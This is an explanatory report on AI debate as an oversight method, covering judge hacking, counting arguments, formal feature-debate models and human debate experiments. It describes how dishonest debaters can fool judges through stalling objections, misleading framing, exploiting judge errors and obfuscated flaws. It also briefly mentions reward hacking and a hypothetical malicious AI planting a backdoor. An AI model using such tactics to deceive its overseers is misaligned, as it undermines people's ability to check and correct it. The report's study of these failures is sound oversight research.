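# Weak and strong arguments in the oversight of AI by debate

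## What makes an argument weak or strong, and how AI debate works

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check without help. Two AI systems argue against each other about a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Developers can then use the verdicts to train the two systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, set out the method. It is now one of several proposals for scalable oversight, the reliable supervision of systems that have knowledge their supervisors lack.

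A persistent worry about debate is that weak arguments take less effort to make than strong ones. A debater can produce ten shallow objections in the time it takes to make one careful demonstration, and a judge with limited patience may not tell them apart. Judges would then reward volume, polish and easy objections, and training on their verdicts would teach models to produce more of these. The worry also applies to older training methods that rely on people's opinions of a model's output.

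### Training on somebody's judgement

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things, scoring the results with a number called the reward, and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The rules of a board game supply the score, but no such rules exist for an essay or a piece of advice, so developers ask people to judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters score or rank a model's outputs, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model using those predictions as the reward. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe this as separating learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, except that an AI judge supplies the ratings.

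Both methods are limited by the judge's blind spots. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task. When the errors are the judge's, the narrower term is judge hacking.

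Irving and colleagues motivate debate by considering progressively harder tasks. On some tasks, a person can show the system what to do. On harder ones, such as making a robot do a backflip, the person cannot do the task but can recognise a good result. On still harder ones, the result may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so somebody has to point it out. That criticism may itself be mistaken and need a reply, and continuing this exchange produces a debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues make a similar case for debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute. They argue that once people can no longer judge a system's actions efficiently, a second system of similar ability can look for the problems.

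### The debate game

The basic game has five rules.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may coincide.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The reward is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

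The judge also needs an instruction, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In their example, the question is where to go on vacation, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it believes that no further statement would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument rather than listing every consideration about beaches and temperatures. A debater who abandons that line midway loses. For example, Alice would lose if she switched to Hawaii, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

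Debate depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings. If the claim holds, a debater's best policy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can.

A mathematical example shows how little work it can take to refute a false claim. Suppose Alice announces how many prime numbers lie below a billion, and the judge cannot recount them. She must also announce the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and Bob names it. They then divide that half in the same way. After about thirty rounds (log₂ of a billion), the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge, who has only had to subtract until then, tests whether it is prime.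 More generally, if the judge is an algorithm limited to polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, debate with perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Without an opponent, the same judge checking a single answer can settle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, and it is only an analogy for human judges, whose accuracy on the final step is not guaranteed.

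One experiment tested debate with handwritten digits in place of language. The debaters saw a whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. Given six random pixels, the classifier identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar committed to different digits and took turns revealing six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. The liar could pick misleading pixels but could not misreport them, so the result is little evidence about debates in which one side asserts something false.

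In the original game nobody has to lie, but most experiments since then assign an honest side to defend the correct answer and a dishonest side to defend an incorrect one. The rules of Michael and colleagues are a fair example. Two people who have read a short story argue about it before a judge who has not. They write opening statements simultaneously and then alternate, using short verified quotations from the story as evidence. Each round, the judge states a probability for each answer and decides whether to continue. The judge's score is log₂ p − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. The small penalty for each extra round reflects a busy overseer's limited time.

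To learn what the opponent in a debate contributes, experimenters need to compare debate with a setup that has no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced one such setup, consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge may ask questions. They describe it as a worst-case version of RLHF. A model trained with RLHF may drift into misleading its raters, but a consultant assigned the wrong answer is instructed to mislead the judge.

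### Weak, strong and persuasive

A strong argument has true premises that give substantial support to its conclusion. A weak argument gives its conclusion little support, even if people find it convincing or the conclusion happens to be true. Many arguments fall in between. Textbook terms differ slightly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* calls an inductive argument strong if its premises would make the conclusion likely, and cogent if the premises are also true. It calls a deductive argument sound if its premises are true and guarantee the conclusion. This report uses "strong" for both sound and cogent arguments.

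An argument's strength depends on the claim it supports or attacks. If the claim is that a program handles every input, passing ten tests is a weak defence because far more inputs remain untested. A proof that covers every case is a strong defence. A complaint about confusing variable names is a weak criticism of the same claim, while an input that makes the program fail is a strong one. Passing ten tests would still be decent evidence that the program usually works on short lists.

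The program could be a binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that a version the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved correct and then tested was still broken. Microsoft's *Does your binary search work?* (2006) explains that such programs fail when the low and high positions add up to more than the largest integer the machine supports. With ordinary 32-bit integers, this requires a list of over a billion entries, which no casual test would include. All four combinations of truth and strength occur for this broken program.

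| | Weak argument | Strong argument |
|---|---|---|
| **True conclusion:** the program fails on some input | Its variable names are confusing. | On a list this long, the two positions add up to more than the largest integer. |
| **False conclusion:** the program handles every input | It passed ten tests. | It passed millions of varied tests, and expert reviewers found no fault in years of use. |

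People tend to resist the bottom right cell. The premises of an argument there could all be true and make its conclusion likely, but likely conclusions are sometimes false. A sound deductive proof could never belong there. Bentley's proof doesn't belong there either, if it treated the positions as whole numbers with no upper limit. Such a proof reasons correctly, but that premise is false of the machine, so the proof doesn't support its conclusion for very long lists.

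Whether an argument is persuasive, meaning likely to move a given judge, is a separate question from whether it is strong. The complaint about variable names might persuade a novice but not an engineer. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), which surveys 103 datasets of rated arguments, similarly separates logical cogency (having acceptable premises that are relevant and sufficient for the conclusion) from rhetorical effectiveness (persuading the audience). *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) lists a third, dialectical dimension, which is how far an argument helps to resolve a disagreement. Cogency requires only that a premise be rationally worthy of belief, so Bentley's proof might well have qualified. The stricter test matters for oversight because a dishonest debater can exploit a false premise that every reasonable judge would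 accept.

### Three claims about cost

People who say that bad arguments have the advantage may mean any of three things, and the three do not stand or fall together.

*Weak arguments take less work to produce than strong ones.* This is clearly true for the program. Ten tests take minutes and a full proof may take days, and an author who had both proved and tested his code still missed the overflow. But the amount of work depends on what the arguer already knows. After 2006, anyone who had read Bloch could produce the strong criticism in one line. Also, a long proof with a mistake in it may take as much work as a correct one.

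RLHF depends on checking an answer being easier than producing one. Leike and colleagues assume this holds for "many tasks", but not for yes-or-no questions, where the answer is one word and checking it may mean solving the problem. They expect checking to become easier again once the user also asks for an explanation, which a debate supplies. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of how the difference varies between tasks. A finished sudoku is trivial to check, adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and a claim that some novel diet is healthy takes a moment to state and years to test. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) hypothesises that criticising a critique is also easier than writing one. It reports some support for this, though the AI systems tested had clear limitations at such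 higher-order criticism.

A check can be easy to run and still fail against a model trained to exploit it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three requirements for a verifier: its acceptances must track the truth, it must take far less work than producing a candidate, and a model trained against it must not be able to systematically win reward for false claims. The paper argues that good verifiers exist today only in formal domains, where proof checkers, running code or the rules of a game can settle the answer, and that human raters and AI judges all fail the third requirement under enough optimization pressure. That may be right, but the measurement it cites is of a fixed reward model, whereas a judge in a debate also hears from an opponent.

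*Asserting takes less effort than refuting.* This is usually called Brandolini's law, after the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini, who wrote in 2013 that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. Climate Home News' *Climate scientists urged to fight back against ‘bullshit’* quotes the environmental scientist Philip Williamson, who expects most researchers who have argued with pseudoscientists online to recognise it. The factor of ten is a quip that nobody derived from data, and Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* calls the law a general observation that is sometimes wrong.

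The second and third claims are compatible because they compare different things. Checking is supposed to take less time than producing a *correct* answer, while refuting is supposed to take more time than producing *any* answer. If asserting takes time a, refuting takes r and producing something correct takes c, then both claims hold when a < r < c. The program fits that pattern, since declaring that it works takes a second, finding the overflow might take a day, and writing a version with a proof might take a week.

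Brandolini's law also seems to conflict with the central claim of debate, and this conflict is more real, although the setup of the debate game removes part of it. The law describes public argument, where the person refuting a claim has to check everything, answer everything and then reach an audience that may have moved on. In the debate game, the opponent is as capable as the liar, the judge must read the reply, and exposing one flaw is enough. A lie can therefore be hard to win with even if it is very easy to tell. But even a single flaw may be hard to find or explain, and the rules alone cannot prevent that.

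### Easy to produce, hard to judge

How quickly a judge can assess an argument depends more on its form than on its strength. Some weak arguments are easy to see through. A judge who knows that a program can receive billions of inputs will quickly recognize that ten tests or the variable names are weak evidence that it is correct. But a hundred-page proof with a false step on page 70 is also weak, and may take weeks to check. An input that breaks the program is a strong criticism, and the judge can check it in moments by running the program or just adding the two positions together. Similarly, in a programming quiz in Communications of the ACM, readers needed only one failing case to show that each of the earlier programs was incorrect, but for version six they had to find an argument that it was correct.

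Help can make an argument easier to check. Reading code to check it is tedious, as Wei notes, but a good set of tests makes it quick. An opponent can also help. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater must name the first mistake, the other defends that step, and the two narrow the disagreement to one inference that the judge can follow. They admit that readers may feel uneasy about this. The method also needs a debater who can find the mistake, so it can fail on an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater can find with reasonable effort.

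### Two harms

The first possible harm is that a weak argument for a false answer persuades the judge. The argument raises the judge's confidence in that answer, and the opponent's reply does not bring it back down. For example, the debater defending the broken program presents ten passed tests in a handsome report, and the judge accepts the program. Training on these verdicts rewards the debater for writing such reports.

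The second is that weak arguments for true answers discredit those answers. Suppose the critic of the same program points out the overflow and also complains about the variable names. The defender answers the complaint at length, and the judge decides that the critic is a nitpicker. Adding a weak argument to a strong one has lowered the judge's confidence in the true answer. Training would then teach an honest debater to make fewer arguments, which might be fine if it drops the complaint and keeps the overflow.

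Some true answers rest on many small pieces of evidence, each giving little support alone, rather than on a single strong argument. A commenter discussing *AI safety via debate* on the GreaterWrong forum objected that the game puts such answers at a disadvantage. Irving and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection in the paper. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a modest piece of evidence only if the debater who offered it overstated its strength. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments can establish whether debates of this kind work.

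## Why weak arguments should be cheaper to produce: counting arguments and simple models

In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a March 2022 post on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, Jan Leike proposed having AI systems do much of the research on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). The plan rests on the premise that judging a research proposal takes less work than writing a good one. An alignment proposal is in effect a long argument that some method will produce a safe system, so the plan fails if bad arguments of this kind are much easier to write than good ones and reviewers cannot tell them apart. Readers argued about this in a forum discussion of the post.

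### Counting the texts that look good

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that selecting proposals because they look promising to a reviewer also selects for proposals that fool the reviewer. In his counting argument, he considers every possible ten-page document that some human evaluator would judge to be a good proposal, and asks how many of these really are good. Being good is a further, complicated condition, and Wentworth says that in a space with very many dimensions, each such condition shrinks the number of remaining documents exponentially. Only a vanishingly small fraction of the documents that look good would then be good. He adds that giving the evaluator some assistance makes little difference.

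Part of this is trivially true, since the documents that meet two conditions can't outnumber those that meet one. But whether the gap is exponential depends on how closely looking good tracks being good. If the evaluator were perfect, every document that looked good would be good, and the second condition would rule out nothing. Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed AI debate, found it obviously wrong that improving evaluators wouldn't make evaluation any easier than generation until they were nearly perfect. Wentworth agreed that this was a crux of their disagreement.

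Christiano thinks fooling the evaluator is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. But when it is long, and critics as well informed as the author are pointing out holes, he expects good work to quickly become easier, though this varies with the kind of work.

He also objected that the count leaves out how anyone comes to write a document. The count applies equally to human authors and AI systems, so it predicts that almost everything people write that looks like good alignment research is persuasive but bad. Christiano called that "kind of true and kind of not true". He would rather estimate the danger by imagining delegating the work to a sociopathic human. Wentworth answered that human authors can inspect their own thinking and so trust the process as well as the output. People also find it harder to fake a whole train of thought than a finished document, which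 he doubts will be true of an AI. This may be right, but it is an argument about processes that the count alone can't support.

Another commenter estimated the counts. Of the 2^10,000 possible strings of 10,000 bits, perhaps 2^1,000 are coherent English, 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and 2^100 are correct. A system that picks at random among the promising proposals therefore needs another 100 bits of selection for correctness, which selecting harder for appearance can't provide. When somebody asked how careful the imagined reviewer was, someone suggested in reply that the promising set shrinks with time. The last column below assumes that the number of correct proposals stays at 2^100.

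| Length of review | Proposals that still look good | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| A quick rating during training | 2^300 | 1 in 2^200 |
| An expert thinking for a day | 2^250 | 1 in 2^150 |
| An expert thinking for a month | 2^200 | 1 in 2^100 |
| An expert thinking for five years | 2^150 | 1 in 2^50 |

Even in the last row, only about one proposal in a quadrillion is correct. But the numbers are made up to illustrate the reasoning, and nobody writes proposals by drawing them at random from everything persuasive. The commenter who began the count acknowledges this, saying that truth-seeking people reach only a tiny part of the persuasive set and that most of what they reach is correct. Counting documents can't show whether training on a reviewer's approval produces something more like a truth-seeking person or more like a random draw.

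The participants also disagreed about how much easier it is to judge work than to produce it in different fields. Christiano sees massive gaps between recognising and producing good work in mathematics, physics and computer science, smaller ones where everything rests on complicated judgements, and alignment somewhere in between. Wentworth replied that evaluation is easy only where people have already found robust definitions of the things they care about, and that alignment has none yet. Both sides cited cryptography. One commenter took its history as a sign that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. Someone replied that recognising a good cipher, or a good attack on one, is still easier than devising it. In response, a commenter guessed that inventing the AES cipher took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning what a good cipher looks like,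 and added that nobody can prove AES secure even now. Recognising a good attack does seem clearly easier than devising one, since one can run it and see whether it works. Checking that a cipher is secure is much harder, because it means establishing that no possible attack will work.

### Judging alone and judging with help

Leike joined the discussion and separated two versions of his premise. In the strong version, people without assistance can tell good proposals from bad ones, or at least avoid accepting bad ones. If so, RLHF might be enough to train a useful AI researcher. He thought this version was probably false, though he wasn't certain that it would fail for the first systems able to do useful research. In the weaker version, people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He was fairly optimistic about this version and repeated the idea in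 a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Debate needs only the weaker version, because the opponent provides the assistance. Wentworth's remark that assistance makes little difference is therefore the part of his argument most relevant to debate, and it is also the part he supports least. Assistance doesn't change the number of good documents, but by pointing out flaws it can greatly reduce the number of bad ones that look good.

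In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), Leike cites some early evidence that AI assistance helps people evaluate work. In an OpenAI experiment, people found 50% more flaws with model-written critiques than they did unaided. The task was easy, however. Leike, Wu and Yeh acknowledge in OpenAI's account of the work that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary of the kind they used. The December post also lists cases where the premise that evaluation is easier than generation fails. Writing one's signature is easier than deciding whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is far easier than recognising that the encrypted file is a picture of a dog.

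### What a judge's error rates imply

A judge who is usually right can still accept mostly weak arguments if strong ones are rare. Suppose that 1% of the arguments a producer might offer are strong, and that the judge accepts 90% of strong arguments and 10% of weak ones. Out of 10,000 arguments, the judge accepts 90 of the 100 strong ones and 990 of the 9,900 weak ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 accepted arguments, about 8%, are strong.

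If the judge accepts only 1% of weak arguments, 99 of them get through and the strong share rises to 90 out of 189, about 48%. Accepting every strong argument while still letting through 10% of the weak ones would hardly help, giving 100 out of 1,090, or 9%. In general,

odds that an accepted argument is strong = (strong ÷ weak among those offered) × (acceptance rate for strong ÷ acceptance rate for weak).

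When nearly all the arguments are weak, the last number in this formula is the one worth reducing. Leike similarly says that precision (the share of accepted proposals that are good) matters much more than recall (the share of good proposals that are accepted). If a very strict judge accepts 10% of strong arguments and 0.1% of weak ones, about half of the accepted arguments are strong. The judge has to read about 500 arguments for each one accepted, but that may be practical if one AI system writes them and another does most of the reading.

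The starting figure of 1% matters just as much, and it is what Christiano and Wentworth disagree about. If half of a competent author's arguments are strong, then 90% of the arguments accepted by the original judge, who has a 10% error rate, are strong.

### Producers who look for the judge's mistakes

All these percentages assume that the producer draws arguments without knowing which weak ones will pass. Redrawing after a rejection doesn't change them, so a producer who keeps drawing until the judge accepts an argument still ends up with a strong one 8% of the time. The percentages no longer hold once the producer learns from the verdicts which weak arguments pass.

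A judge who accepts 10% of weak arguments on average probably doesn't accept every kind of weak argument at the same rate. Perhaps the judge rejects nearly all of the short ones and accepts nearly all of those with an impressive table of statistics. Once a producer discovers this, it can put a table in every weak argument, and the judge's error rate on the weak arguments it receives rises from 10% towards 100%. If 1% of the producer's 10,000 arguments are still strong, the judge then accepts 90 strong arguments and 9,900 weak ones. Only 0.9% of the accepted arguments are strong, slightly worse than if the judge had accepted everything unread. The producer also has little reason to keep writing strong arguments, since the weak ones now win at least as often and take less work.

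Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect this to happen when AI systems write alignment research, even if the systems don't intend to deceive anyone. Training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Leike had accepted a version of this problem in his December post, where he warned that inputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. Go programs that play far better than any human still lose to simple tricks. He also imagines a malicious AI that plants a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would find nothing wrong with the code.

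Researchers have studied how quickly this happens by training models against particular judges. In theory, debate should slow it down, because the opponent is searching too. An opponent who gains by exposing the empty table will do so if it notices the problem and the judge understands the explanation. A producer can also search for strong arguments, as mathematicians do when they look for a proof. Search does worse than a random draw when the judge's mistakes are easier to find than strong arguments and nobody else points those mistakes out.

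### A debate about features

The calculations so far treat judging as a single reading, but *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models the exchange between the debaters. In its *feature debate*, a world is an endless list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features. The debaters must give the value of some function f of those features, which is also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, f is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both debaters see the whole world. They state answers a₁ and a₂, then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N.

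The judge begins with the correct probabilities for every possible world, updates them by Bayes' rule as features come out, and finishes with an expected value f̂. The first debater's score is

|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|,

and the second debater's score is the negative of this, so whoever's answer lies closer to the judge's final belief wins. A random draw decides who starts. Kovařík and Carey leave out lying about a feature, on the ground that the opponent would point out the lie and the judge could check that one feature and penalise the liar. In this model, then, a false answer can win only through the choice of which truths to reveal and the limit on their number.

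If the answer depends on no more than N features, either debater can reveal all of them without the other's cooperation, so the judge will reach the right answer and a debater gains nothing by stating a different one. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

Suppose a claim is true only if six particular features all equal 1, where each feature is 0 or 1 with even odds. Suppose also that the claim is in fact true, and that each side of the debate gets four turns. The judge initially gives the claim a probability of (1/2)⁶, or 1/64. The honest side reveals one relevant feature per turn, and each one doubles this probability. After four turns, two features are still unknown, and the probability is (1/2)², or 1/4. The dishonest side doesn't need any evidence. It fills its turns with irrelevant features, and if it answered 0 while the honest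 side answered 1, it wins by half a point.

When the debaters can choose their own answers, Kovařík and Carey's result on optimal play implies that both should give the claim a probability of 1/4, because the judge will end up assigning that probability. Training would therefore reward a debater most for answering 1/4, even if it knows the claim is true.

A shrewder judge could avoid this failure. The judge in the model treats the revealed features as if nobody had chosen them. But if the claim were false, at least one of the six features would be 0, and the debater denying the claim could disprove it by revealing that feature. A debater who reveals other features almost certainly has no such feature to reveal, and a judge who noticed this could accept the claim after a single round. Irving and colleagues' prime-counting example works the same way, since one debater makes a claim about a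 whole range and the other has to say where it fails. Kovařík and Carey consider such high-level claims critical to the success of debate, but their simple model doesn't contain any. So the six-feature example is mainly an objection to judges who wait for a complete proof when they could ask for a counterexample. It still applies to some extent where counterexamples are hard to find, because an opponent's failure to produce one is then only weak evidence that there are none.

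Some questions leave the judge uncertain until the last moment. If the answer is whether an odd number of the K features equal 1, knowing all but one of them still leaves even odds. If 1s are rare, the judge instead becomes confident after every turn that no more are coming, and switches to the opposite answer each time one appears. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for this kind of instability by reversing the speaking order and seeing whether the scores change much. A large change means that the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. A small change doesn't guarantee that the debate is tracking it, since in the example with six features the order makes no difference and the judge is still wrong by 3/4.

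### Cheap objections and expensive replies

Kovařík and Carey's stalling construction comes closer to the everyday complaint about weak arguments. They multiply f by a second function S(x, y), where x and y are two further features that can take any value from 0 to 1. S is 0 if x is exactly 1 and y is not, and 1 otherwise. An x of exactly 1 is so unlikely that the judge initially ignores the possibility. If x is 1, the dishonest side can reveal it, and the judge's estimate immediately drops to 0. The honest side must then use a turn to reveal that y is also 1, which restores the estimate to its previous value.

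So far each side has used one turn. But the construction also works with a problem that disappears only if k separate features all equal 1, and the honest side then needs k turns to answer a single turn. For instance, a critic of a correct program might truthfully point out that one function never checks for an empty list. The defender then has to show, for every place that calls the function, that it never passes an empty list.

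Suppose that each side has ten turns and the claim again rests on six coin-flip features. Without interruptions, the honest side reveals all six and wins. If the dishonest side raises two objections that each take three turns to answer, the honest side has four turns left for its own case, and the judge again finishes at a probability of 1/4. A third such objection leaves the honest side one turn, and the judge finishes at 1/32. An objection near the end can do even more damage, because there may be no time to answer it.

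The judge has good reason to take the objection in this construction seriously, because it is excellent evidence against the claim given what the judge knows at that moment. It loses its force only when the replies arrive. This makes the result more worrying, since better reasoning about the revealed features wouldn't protect the judge. Kovařík and Carey mention a possible second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but they warn that it might be harder to judge than the original question.

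### True answers with many small supports

Debate does better in the model when each argument is an independent piece of evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Each argument then multiplies the judge's odds by some factor, and a debater's best strategy is to reveal their strongest arguments. The speaking order stops mattering, and there is only one best answer. The remaining error comes from evidence that neither side had time to present.

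That error can still be large when the true answer depends on many weak arguments. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, the honest side has twelve arguments that each double the odds in its favour, and the dishonest side has two that each multiply the odds for its own answer by sixteen. Together, the arguments favour the honest answer by 16 to 1. After two turns each, however, the judge has heard factors of 4 for the honest answer and 256 against it, and ends at 64 to 1 against. The sides are level after eight turns, and the judge reaches the correct odds only after twelve. Kovařík and Carey point out that if both sides present their strongest arguments first, later ones can be no stronger than those already heard. A judge who also knows how many relevant features there are can then work out how far the final belief might be from the truth.

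Another formal model, in Heckett's *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025), makes the more optimistic assumption that the party on the right side will generally have more and better arguments to choose from. In one case he considers, a politician listening to two economists sets up a game that reveals roughly how many examples each had available. The number of available arguments is useful evidence in that setting. But the examples have to be real, because if a debater can invent them freely, their number is not evidence of who is right.

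*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) considers debaters who are trying only to win and can send any message without penalty. It proves that in the worst case, even the best judge does no better than one who ignores the transcript. The paper compares this to "cheap talk" in economics, where a sender whose interests conflict with the receiver's can also say anything without penalty. This worst case assumes the least helpful of the possible equilibria. In feature debate, by contrast, Kovařík and Carey's judge learns something from every relevant turn because the debaters can't make features up, but most of what people argue about doesn't come with that guarantee.

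### How far the models carry over

Models of this kind can prove that a failure is possible under stated conditions. In feature debate, a dishonest side can win without making a false statement, even if the judge makes no calculation errors. The model can't show how often this happens in real debates, because its difficult questions were designed to be difficult. Kovařík and Carey ask which real debates have independent evidence or distracting arguments, but leave the answer to later work.

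Real debaters and judges also differ from the idealised ones in ways that could help either side. A human judge may start with the wrong probabilities, and a debater may find something like a bug in the judge's reasoning, or try bribes and threats. A losing debater may complicate the discussion on purpose, as Go players do, hoping for a chance to recover. Real debaters can also summarise. An honest one might answer twenty objections by pointing out that they all rest on the same mistake, a reply that no move in feature debate allows.

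More recent theoretical work has designed better debate rules instead of analysing simple ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol in which one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other looks for a flawed one. Following the rules honestly and correctly is the best strategy for both debaters on every individual question, whatever the opponent does. The paper also proves that no protocol that can only ask the human for verdicts could guarantee this with substantially fewer human judgements. When debaters have limited computing power, an obfuscated argument may contain a flaw that neither side can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) builds this limit on computing power into the game.

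### Debate among people

People have long argued in front of audiences, so human institutions might offer some evidence about whether the truth tends to win. *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, a forum post summarising a conversation with Wentworth, compares AI debate with public discourse and markets.

Public discourse looks discouraging. In the post's example, the case for a minimum wage fits into a few sentences, while the case against it requires an explanation of supply and demand that might fill a slim textbook, with something for the other side to nitpick on every page. The example is a poor one, because economists still disagree about minimum wages, and a footnote in the post concedes that more sophisticated arguments for them may succeed. But the worry about length doesn't depend on it. A commenter replied that it is good to penalise length, since longer arguments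 have more steps that could be wrong. That is true on average, since twenty independent steps that are each 95% likely to be right are all right only 36% of the time. But penalising length still hurts an honest debater whose twenty steps are all correct.

Public discourse is also a poor match for the debate game, as another commenter suggested, because people often have social goals that distract them from the truth. Courts are a closer match because they have two opposed advocates, a judge or jury who must hear both, and penalties for lying under oath. But it is hard to measure how often courts get the answer right, since there is rarely a way to learn the right answer apart from the trial.

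In an efficient market, competition pushes the price of a lollipop down to what it costs to make, even if buyers expect three times the pleasure they will get. But those buyers will buy too many lollipops. Likewise, competition between debaters makes their arguments as persuasive as possible to the judge they have, so it persuades a biased judge of the wrong things more efficiently. Leike's December post gives nutritional supplements as a real example of a product that buyers can't evaluate. Testing them takes expensive laboratory equipment, and many lack the benefits or ingredients their makers claim.

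Leike finds peer review more encouraging. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Yet when the conference had separate committees review the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree about 62% of the time, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since two committees that both overrated polished writing would agree quite often. Leike claims only that reviewing is easier than writing for the task of getting a paper into NeurIPS.

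Human institutions also have an easier task because most scientists who submit a flawed paper believe it and haven't tried thousands of versions to see which flaws the reviewers miss. A participant in the 2022 discussion similarly argued that alignment proposals written by people may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected them for looking safe while being unsafe. Training an AI debater on a judge's verdicts is much closer to that kind of selection, so reviewers' good record with human authors is only limited evidence that they could cope with such a debater.

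## Long arguments with hidden flaws, and protocols designed against them

In feature debate, an opponent could easily expose a lie, because it would concern one number that both debaters can see. In a long argument, though, the opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong. Researchers encountered this problem when they had people play the debate game and try hard to win with false answers.

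### Debates between people

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported on a series of these debates. The questions were physics problems about things such as icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and the debaters knew more physics than the judges. The first judges were online workers, who often judged carelessly. The team then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debated problems would still be hard for them.

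Barnes told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. People pretended to be the models and played strategically, and when a dishonest tactic worked, the team changed the rules to stop it. Barnes and Christiano give examples instead of win rates, so their results are good evidence about which tactics are available but weak evidence about how often they succeed.

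Some dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. The team then gave debates a fixed structure to address this. Each debater states a set of claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the next round deals with a single disputed claim. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

This structure allowed misleading framing. A debater defending a useless medicine might truthfully describe three patients who took it and recovered. The honest debater has to choose one claim to attack, but every claim is true. The team therefore added to each round the question of which answer is better given everything the debaters have just said, and an honest debater can choose to argue about that instead. The judge's task also changed from deciding whether a statement is true to deciding which of two answers is better, because even a simple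 statement can be hard to call true or false, such as "The King of France is bald" when France has no king.

Ambiguous language needed a different fix, so the team used cross-examination. A debater might say that a ball "speeds up" and decide only later whether this meant more metres per second or more turns per minute. Under cross-examination, the organisers save a copy of the model when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of the debate after that point, so it can't pick whichever meaning is now convenient. A dishonest debater must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent a fixed target, or risk having its copies contradict it. When the debaters are human, a teammate who has read the debate only up to that statement answers the questions instead.

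The team also had to change the scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever is closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score debaters by how much evidence the outcome gives for one debater's estimate over the other's. The dishonest debater gains about 0.03 bits when the claim is true and loses about 7.6 bits when it is false, so the honest debater leads by about 0.12 bits on average.

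### A false step that neither side can find

None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. The honest debater knows the conclusion of such an argument is wrong, but can say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the conclusion depends on all of them. A critic who checks 20 steps at random finds the false one 2% of the time, and would have to check 500 to have an even chance. The judge learns almost nothing when those 20 checks find no error. If the judge initially thought it equally likely that the argument was sound or had one false step, the probability of a false step falls only from 50% to 49.5%. If 50 of the 1,000 steps were false, however, 20 checks would find at least one about 64% of the time.

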